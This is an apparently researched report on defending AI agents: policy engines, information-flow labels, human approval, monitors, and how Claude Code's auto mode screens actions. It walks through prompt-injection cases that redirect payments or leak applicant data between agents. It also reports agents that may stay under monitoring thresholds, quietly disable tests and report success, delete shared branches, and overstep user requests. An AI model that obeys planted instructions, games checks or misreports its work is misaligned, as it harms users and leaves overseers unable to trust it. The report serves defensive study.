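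An agent might also learn to stay just under the thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that current agents don't do this, but call the assumption fragile, especially for an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores. Designers disagree about how much to tell a blocked agent. FORGE explains each refusal so that the agent can correct itself. In simulated airline customer service, this raised the share of tasks that three models completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one model did slightly worse. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the agent no explanation or second attempt, so that nobody can use the refusals to find a plan that gets through.

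### The case for deterministic rules

A deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same inputs. Kaptein and colleagues insist on deterministic rules mainly so that auditors can check decisions. An auditor who has the path, the proposed action and the shared state at the time can rerun the rule and confirm the result. If a language model had judged the email instead, the same email might pass one day and fail the next, and the company couldn't use the log to show that it had applied its policy consistently.

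Security is another reason. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past more than a dozen defences that rely on a model's judgement, and defeated one combination of them every time. A planted instruction can't affect a rule that checks only labels, unless the attacker can change the labels.

Such rules can also be checked quickly. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE typically took less than a thousandth of a second to decide. Responding to a blocked action adds more time than the check itself, which is partly why tasks in the experiment with the merger plans took between 35% and 104% longer with enforcement.

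A deterministic rule can also attach obligations to its decision to allow or refuse an action. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a design proposal from the vendor SuperAgentX AI, does this for each decision. For example, the engine might allow an email on condition that a person approves it and the software keeps a record.

If a rule's author forgets a condition, the rule fails in the same way every time, and an attacker who finds the gap can keep using it. Companies usually write their policies in ordinary prose, and someone has to turn them into code. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate them, but warn that it can drop a clause or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

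Some questions, such as whether a friendly email hints at a merger, are also hard to reduce to a rule, so a company may want a model-based check for them. In Kaptein and colleagues' framework, that check is one more step on the path, and a deterministic rule can then use its result.

### Tracking the data as well as the steps

The data policy in the worked example is crude: once the agent has read one health record, every external email it proposes in that task scores at least 0.75, even one that only says the office closes at noon. Information-flow control is more precise. The software labels each piece of data, works out a label for anything the agent produces from it, and checks the labels before each action.

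The labels usually cover confidentiality, meaning who may read the data, and integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have written it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One of them, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't entitled to them yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second. A reply that the agent writes after reading both could contain something from either, so its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

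{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco isn't on the resulting list, so the agent can't send him the reply by itself. If Priya had copied him in, the list would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply. This example involves no attack, so a filter for planted instructions would have found nothing.

Integrity labels combine in a similar way, and anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if nothing untrusted has influenced the decision. It may send data only to people entitled to read it.

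The labels have to be conservative because nobody can reliably trace a fact through a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) explains that a model can reword what it has read, let it affect a decision without repeating it, or store it in memory for a later session. Most designs therefore assume that everything the model has read influences everything it writes. This is safe, but a single email from a stranger can make the whole session untrusted and prevent the agent from doing anything important.

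The main designs are meant to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the actions. They build on Willison's 2023 idea of having a second model with no tools read the untrusted text.

In FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, the planner gets a placeholder such as "email 1" instead of the email's text. It can have the second model summarise the email, then forward the summary without reading it. If the planner needs information from the email, the second model can be limited to answering yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. The planner can also open the email, but doing so makes its session untrusted.

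CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is stricter. Its planner receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before the system reads any outside data. An instruction planted in that data might corrupt a summary, but it can't add a step to the program.

SPA also plans first and checks the labels for the whole plan before the first step. It keeps the labels on stored data too. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves invoice details on Monday, including a bank account number that an attacker has inserted. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the software had dropped the label overnight, the attacker's account number would look like the company's own data.

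### What these designs stop, and what they cost

Researchers mostly test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In the attack tests, some of the data the agent reads contains planted instructions. *SecureClaw*, a paper on a competing design, includes a test of CaMeL's published code, adapted to the same benchmark.

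| Design and tester | Model | Successful attacks, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | Office work 75% → 59%; banking 99% → 53% |
| FIDES's policy in FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 84% → 33% |
| FORGE's own policy, Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 84% → 63% |
| SPA's label checks, Girrens and Wang | GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |

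In the test reported by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Part of CaMeL's shortfall may come from the adaptation.

Every design in these tests stopped nearly all the attacks but lost a good deal of useful work. The percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable because the models and set-ups differ. For example, Palumbo and colleagues tested FIDES's policy inside their own system, while Costa and colleagues tested FIDES as they had built it.

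SPA's results are the clearest evidence that label checks can make an agent less useful. Planning first had already reduced successful attacks to four in 949. The label checks stopped those four, but they also rejected so many legitimate plans that the agent completed only 29% of its ordinary tasks instead of 53%. In a version where each task extended over several requests, adding the checks reduced successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%.

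Newer models also resist these particular attacks much better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to groups of agents. When the agents had no special protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Companies may still need information-flow control, however, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. The paper cites a large test in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model.

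The guarantees have limits too. FIDES controls direct flows of data, but someone who can observe an agent's actions may still learn something from them. If the agent cancels a meeting with a supplier just after reading a confidential file, the supplier may guess why. A planted instruction can still make the second model write a false summary. None of these designs prevents the model from making ordinary mistakes, such as paying the right supplier twice.

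### Recovering some of the lost work

The rules directly cause much of the lost work. Costa and colleagues found that many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the integrity rule forbids. The manufacturer's invoice agent has the same problem because it pays amounts that suppliers send by email. Any email could come from an attacker, so a strict rule would stop every payment.

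One solution is to use a narrower rule. FORGE's own policy checks whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the destination comes from an acceptable source, rather than whether the agent has read anything untrusted. The invoice agent could then take the amount from the email as long as the account number came from the company's supplier file. Agents completed 63% of tasks under this policy, compared with 33% under FIDES's policy, and only slightly more attacks got through.

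Another approach is to tell the planner the rules. Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, did this in Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37 over the whole benchmark) and completed nearly as many tasks.

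Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these designs. In practice, companies often make an unprotected agent ask permission before every consequential action, while an agent with label checks has to ask only when an action breaks a rule. They therefore used the o3-mini model to measure the share of tasks that each agent completed without human help. The unprotected agent completed 24%, the same agent with label checks 36%, FIDES 50% and Prudentia 59%. By this measure, information-flow control makes an agent more useful. The argument is strong, but it applies only to companies that would otherwise require all those approvals.

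The remaining approvals matter a great deal. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a similar system for agents that type commands into a computer. When the researchers refused every approval request, the share of office-style knowledge tasks it completed fell from 88.2% to 58.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, it fell only from 67.8% to 61.8%. A company that wants an agent to run overnight, with nobody there to approve anything, should therefore test it on that company's own tasks. (Whether people make good decisions when they do approve is a separate question.)

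Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, try to contain the untrusted data instead. When their agent has to read something risky, it starts a temporary copy of itself to read the material and return a result in a fixed format, so the original session stays trusted. They report that agents completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Their benchmarks, one of which they created, differ from those used for FIDES and CaMeL, so these figures don't show that APPA is better than either.

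Companies can already experiment with information-flow control in Microsoft's Agent Framework for developers and, as an experimental option, in the command-line version of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The Copilot version doesn't yet cover every tool, and its labels are broad. It treats material from a public code repository as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted, although an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into the private one.

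### When agents pass data to each other

Protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly handled the text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats that agent's requests as trusted. The messaging agent followed the planted instruction by also emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

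Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the data loses its untrusted label when it passes from one agent to another. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately, so the receiving planner receives an instruction such as "send the attached content to this person" but not the content itself. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The drop in completed tasks was smaller for the strongest models than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

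The 0.2% is low partly because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit this weakness, but every attack that got past the individually protected agents exploited it. Multi-CaMeL has also been shown to work only where each agent takes requests from a single superior. In the bank, the research agent might take requests from several departments and share a memory with other agents. The designers would have to keep the labels attached whenever an agent wrote to that memory or read from it.

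## Human approval of agents' actions

A policy engine can pause an agent and request a person's approval, but this prevents harm only if the person notices what is wrong. Companies mostly choose among four approval arrangements. The table applies each to the manufacturer's invoice agent, which has received a bill for 440 parts when the order was for 400.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Main weakness |
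|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses every tool call, from opening the invoice to sending the payment | One dangerous request is easy to miss among dozens of harmless ones |
| Approving a plan | Reads the proposed steps before the agent starts, and can change them | The plan doesn't show details the agent fills in later, such as the account number |
| Approving high-stakes steps | Decides only on steps the company has singled out, such as the payment | Nobody checks a harmful step that the company didn't think to include |
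| Reviewing afterwards | Checks the finished work or the log | The money has already gone |

Some people also watch an agent while it works and step in when necessary, according to interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026). This is difficult when the agent works quickly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising agents that operate graphical interfaces, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

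Approving an agent's plan seems to prevent some problems but doesn't help much once one occurs. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took problematic actions less often when people worked from a plan, but these people were not correspondingly better at correcting such actions when they did appear. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later step. A plan that includes "Pay the supplier", for example, doesn't show which account the money will go to, so a company that approves plans may still want a separate approval for the payment.

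### How Dayos and Tencent decide

IMDA recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

Dayos, the automation company that replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent, turned these considerations into a procedure. It scored every type of ticket on three questions. How bad would a mistake be? Can the company undo it? Could a person realistically review each step? According to IMDA, the scores put each type into one of three tiers:

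| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolves the ticket with the employee who raised it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of software to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

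Dayos relies on an engineer's approval only in the middle tier. It considers the riskiest work unsuitable for the agent even if a person approves each step.

The first tier depends on mistakes being reversible, but some may not be. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but somebody may already have read the files. The employee who asked for the access is also unlikely to object to getting too much. A company that copies this scheme might move requests for access to sensitive files up a tier. IMDA reports that the new system saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence costs, but does not say how many tickets the agent resolved wrongly.

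Tencent bases approval on the type of action instead of the type of task. By default, its coding agent CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but needs approval to edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or make network requests. Approval to edit files lasts for the session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Users set rules that allow outside tools, block them or make CodeBuddy ask first, and they must confirm that they trust each new tool server. Users and companies can loosen these settings for uses such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them for projects with access to passwords or live systems.

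These defaults reduce the number of approval requests but carry some risk. Reading is harmless only if the agent can't pass on what it reads. A shell command can do far more damage than an edit, yet its approval lasts longer. Tencent partly compensates by asking for approval again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as one that fetches a web page but also writes an unexpected file.

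### Why people stop reading the requests

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. Both, along with ordinary work pressure, lead to rubber-stamping, which means approving without really checking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent.

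Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Neither figure proves much by itself. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having spotted a danger. But the contrast suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. Many users avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of its command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands, often one broad enough to allow almost anything. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started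 with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming people's files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the user approved a request that didn't explain what would happen (a few reports involved both). One such request showed only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

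Developers who are careful in other ways still often seem to approve agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because the code won't show that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who didn't). This difference remained after adjusting for how much people used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more. The figures come from developers'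 own accounts of their habits, not from observation.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission requests. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions.

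The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, whereas the automated check performed equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reported that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused six that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

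| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company uses both checks and stops any command that either one flags, it stops 943 commands, or 89.6%. The automated check alone stops 937, or 89.0%, so having a person read every request stops 6 more, an increase of about half a percentage point.

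Human approval adds so little partly because people were less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 13.6% of all the commands. At that rate they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier missed, but they refused six, or 5%. Perhaps those commands also looked less alarming to people.

If the tester could have overruled the automated check, the two together would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%. That figure is too low, because people would probably look harder at a request that came with a warning, but an independent experiment suggests that the danger of letting people overrule the check is real.

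In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve or reject every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. This second group still approved 46% of the actions that overstepped, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything.

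Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since some users might want the lounge pass. Nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. But if the automated check had blocked the actions it referred to users, none of the seven would have happened. A company that wants a firm limit should make the block final or require someone other than the user to lift it.

### How far to trust the comparison

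Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents can work for longer without interruption. It published the experiment to explain why it was making the automated check the default on most of its plans. The check is not yet the default for large companies on the Enterprise plan, where administrators can set or disable it for everyone. In a blog post about the change, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people for approval every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He notes that the check still let through 11% of the commands.

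The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Nobody knows which effect was larger. Yan's participants did much better, blocking about 60% of the oversteps when they decided on every action, but they answered only 18 requests, all in plain language. People's detection rate therefore varies a great deal with the setting, and 13.6% shouldn't be treated as a constant. Even so, the automated check's detection rate was more than six times that of the testers.

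The experiment also measured only how often the testers and the automated check stopped harmful commands, so a check that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often either of them stopped harmless commands during the experiment.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use, looking at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

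This is weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 automated ones. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 automated sessions per 10,000, and manual approval would be slightly safer. The true flagging rates could instead make the automated check look better than it does now, but Anthropic doesn't report them. People also choose which mode to use, and they may choose differently for risky work.

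There is strong evidence that someone who approves a long stream of commands catches few of the dangerous ones, but much weaker evidence on how much safer an automated check makes a company.

### Keeping people for rare, high-stakes decisions

Even if human approval adds so little, Anthropic doesn't recommend removing it entirely. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure.

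One argument for keeping human approval is that people may know things the agent and the software don't. In the invoice case, the agent's evidence that 440 parts arrived is a delivery note attached to the supplier's own email. An automated check might find nothing wrong with the payment, but the purchasing manager can phone the warehouse and ask whether the parts arrived. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone.

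The potential gain is also larger than the Anthropic experiment suggests. If a careful reviewer had caught half of the 116 commands the software missed, the two together would have stopped 995 of 1,053, or 94.5%. When the company can't recover a payment, that improvement may be well worth a few minutes of a manager's time. Approval also gives the company a named person who answers for the decision.

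The usual proposal is therefore to ask people for approval less often. Microsoft has argued to NIST that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires, and found that sending the reviewer more actions first improved safety and then reduced it. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. The simulation used only 125 actions and no real reviewers, but its result is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured.

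Asking less often isn't enough, however. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote standing rules in advance, telling the assistant to allow, ask about or never take actions such as spending money or deleting things. They received 11 requests on average instead of 18, but approved 67% of the oversteps they saw, and overall blocked only about 40%. The main reason was that 81% of their rules said "ask", which merely postponed the decision. (Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.)

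It is also hard to know which actions to refer to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested ways of routing questions to either a person or a model, including by how confident each was. Some methods raised accuracy and others lowered it, and on average they achieved little of the possible gain. A company is probably better off using criteria it can check, such as the amount of money involved or whether the action can be undone, than letting the agent decide when it needs help.

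An approval request should give the approver enough information to decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only a one-line raw command. Tencent's agent adds a plain explanation of complicated commands, including any side effects. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the action can be undone. For the invoice, the manager's request could read: "Approve payment for 440 parts? The order was for 400. The only evidence of delivery comes from the supplier. The bank may not be able to recover this payment."

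If the manager who must approve an agent's payment is on holiday, the payment should wait or go to a deputy. IMDA advises refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it.

### Measuring whether people really check

IMDA suggests treating a low override rate (the share of the agent's actions that reviewers reject or change) and a short response time as signs of rubber-stamping. It also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

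The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad, an excellent reviewer's override rate is only one percentage point higher than that of a careless reviewer who approves everything. A rate that falls over time could mean that the reviewers are getting tired or that the agent is improving.

Some evidence supports using response time to judge how carefully people review an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks in which a coding agent sometimes produced faulty code that still passed the visible tests. The programmers found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 5.8 minutes on the ones where they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it takes to fix a fault, so the figures overstate how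 well response time indicates careful review. Approving a request in two seconds is still a bad sign if it takes a minute to read, but a slow approval might only mean that the reviewer was doing something else.

Reviewers' confidence doesn't reliably show whether they have caught a fault. In 79% of the tasks where the programmers missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their alertness also faded quickly. They caught the fault in 12 of 24 cases when the faulty task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a company shouldn't judge its reviewers by how they perform just after an incident.

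The most direct measure, which Anthropic used, is to insert a known bad request and see whether the reviewer refuses it. The manufacturer could send its managers one false payment request a month, with the payment software set to block it so that no money leaves. After a year it would have 12 results, enough to distinguish managers who catch nine in ten from those who catch two in ten, but not from those who catch eight in ten.

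## Detecting misuse and harmful actions as they happen

People who approve a long stream of requests catch few of the dangerous ones, so companies also use monitors, which are programs that check what a chat assistant or agent does and raise an alarm or block harmful actions. Suppliers often call their monitors "real-time", which can mean that the monitor stops a harmful action or only that a dashboard updates every few seconds. A company therefore needs to know what it can still prevent when the alarm goes off.

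Suppose an instruction planted in an email leads the manufacturer's invoice agent to request a payment to a criminal's account, and then several more.

| When the check finishes | What the company can still prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | The first payment | Every checked action has to wait |
| Later in the same session | The remaining payments | The first payment has gone |
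| Minutes or days afterwards | The same attack on another invoice | All the payments have gone |

Which row a monitor belongs in depends on when the action takes effect as well as how fast the monitor runs. If the bank releases payments in a batch at five o'clock, a check that takes ten minutes can still stop a payment from earlier in the afternoon, whereas even a two-second check is too late for an email that left immediately. Many chat assistants display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a monitor that waits for the complete reply can only remove text that the employee may already have read.

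Engineers call a check synchronous if the action waits for it, and asynchronous or offline if it doesn't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes asynchronous monitoring from blocking interventions. Offline monitoring is still useful to a company that blocks some actions, because it can use slower methods and compare many sessions.

### What a monitor can examine

A monitor can examine the conversation, the agent's tool calls or the model's reasoning, the working text many models write before they answer or act.

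| What it examines | Misuse or harm it can catch | Misuse or harm it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An employee asks for a fake hotel receipt | An agent deletes customer records and replies "All done" |
| Tool calls | An agent tries to pay an account that isn't on file | An employee copies a fake receipt from the assistant's reply |
| Reasoning | An agent writes that it shouldn't switch off a test, then does so | An agent does harm without mentioning it in its reasoning |

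In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In some, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. Someone who read only the final message could easily have missed this.

However, companies can't count on having a model's reasoning. Some providers give customers only a summary of it, and the text may leave out what matters. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Checks on actions don't depend on honest reasoning, but they can miss a harmful plan made up of ordinary-looking steps. Anthropic therefore considers monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions complementary.

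### How a monitor decides

The simplest method is a threshold on an amount or a count, such as an alarm when anyone opens more than 50 customer records in an hour. This catches a departing salesperson who copies the whole customer list in an afternoon, but not one who copies 40 records a day for a month.

Anomaly detection compares behaviour with what is normal for that person or agent. If someone steals an accounts clerk's password and uses the assistant to search payroll files at three in the morning, the search stands out even if it involves only a few records. But if an employee was already looking up colleagues' salaries when the baseline was set, those searches won't stand out. A harmless change, such as the clerk moving to the payroll team, can also trigger an alarm.

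A classifier sorts each message or action into classes such as allowed and blocked. Because it responds to more than exact words, it can recognise a request for a fake receipt even if an employee calls it "a replacement for one I lost, but make it £90 more". It may miss the same fraud if the employee spreads it over several messages, asking first for a blank receipt template, then for the hotel's address and then for a typical room rate.

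One language model can also judge another's work by reading the record of a session alongside written instructions. This kind of classifier is slower but can take more context into account. Zhang's judges each had a definition of the bad behaviour, a procedure for detecting it, worked examples and a fixed answer format. They also recorded whether each case was hard to decide and whether it was severe. Such a judge can catch an agent that claims to have converted a test it actually deleted, but it can miss a harmful action if the agent has written a persuasive excuse for it.

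Many classifiers and judges produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which the monitor raises an alarm. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a monitor that gave each agent's record a number between 0 and 1. The researchers set the cut-off so that the monitor flagged 5% of sessions in which the agent had done only its assigned task. They could then measure how much bad behaviour the monitor caught at that rate. A lower cut-off would have caught more bad behaviour but also flagged more innocent sessions. At a 5% false-positive rate, a company with 10,000 innocent sessions a day would get 500 false alarms daily.

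### Misuse of chat assistants, and what the provider can see

A monitor for employees' chats needs information about the company's rules and who is asking. "What does Priya earn?" is a normal question from the payroll manager and may be misuse from anyone else. No classifier can distinguish the two from the words alone, so the company should use access rights to control who can get the answer. Access rights won't stop a request for a fake receipt, because it needs no confidential data. But the person asking may be training staff to spot fraud, so it is safer to refuse the request and have someone look into it than to start disciplinary proceedings automatically.

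Outsiders who use a public chatbot have less to lose. They may try to jailbreak it, extract confidential information or obtain credits they aren't owed. According to IMDA, employees at Stability Solutions, a data-verification software company, vet outsiders' messages before the company's first public-facing agent receives them, to remove attacks and intrusive questions. This unusually cautious check happens before any action takes effect, but it would be slow and expensive for a busy customer-service assistant. Stability Solutions expects to drop it as the agent improves.

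The model's provider may also be monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions classifiers that check the inputs to its released models. A provider enforces its own acceptable use policy, though, not its customer's. It may block a request for help with a weapon, but it has no reason to object when the broadband company's assistant gives £30 for a fault that never happened.

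Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Suppose 200 of the broadband company's customers complain about slow connections in one month, in almost identical words, and each receives a £30 credit. Each chat looks ordinary, but together they may be a £6,000 fraud, which the company can detect by comparing its chats. An attacker might also ask one company's assistant about a software flaw, then use a second company's assistant to write the program that exploits it. Neither company can see both conversations, but a provider that serves both companies might be able to connect them.

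Providers investigate misuse on this scale. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which outsiders abused its models, and labels the groups responsible. It argues that AI adds more risk across a whole cyberattack than through exploit writing alone, which is a reason to look beyond single requests. But comparing conversations takes time and usually happens after the first ones have ended, so it is better at preventing the next attack than at stopping the current one. It also requires somebody to keep records that link people's conversations, and a customer may have chosen a strict data-retention contract to avoid such records.

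A provider's monitoring can also stop working without its customers knowing. Anthropic uses blocking classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors for eleven months until April 2026. Those weren't ordinary customer chats, but the failure shows why a company shouldn't assume a filter is still on because it was on at launch. A company can check its own filters by regularly sending a harmless test message that should trigger them.

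### How auto mode checks a coding agent

Anthropic has described in detail how Claude Code's auto mode decides which actions to allow. Suppose a developer at the broadband company asks Claude Code to fix a fault in the billing program and "clean up old branches". (A branch is a separate version of the code that someone is working on.) In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, each action went through some or all of these steps:

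1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run without further checks. So do actions that the developer has already allowed through a narrow rule, such as running a program that tidies the code's layout. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the check.
2. **Edits to the project.** Claude Code can change files in the project's folder without further checks, since developers can review and undo these changes with version control.
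3. **Fast filter.** A language model checks everything else, including commands to the operating system, web requests and changes outside the project. It gives only a yes or a no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower second stage.** If the filter says no problem exists, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
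5. **Scan of incoming content.** When a tool returns a file, web page or other result, a separate check looks for planted instructions before the agent reads it. If it finds any, it adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust the content and keep to the user's request. It doesn't remove the content.

In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block the same action in the developer's case, because the request was vague, the deletion can't be undone, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

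To make such decisions, the model follows more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. An action's relevance to the user's goal isn't enough. A company can add its own rules and list the systems it trusts, which by default include only the code repository the developer is working in.

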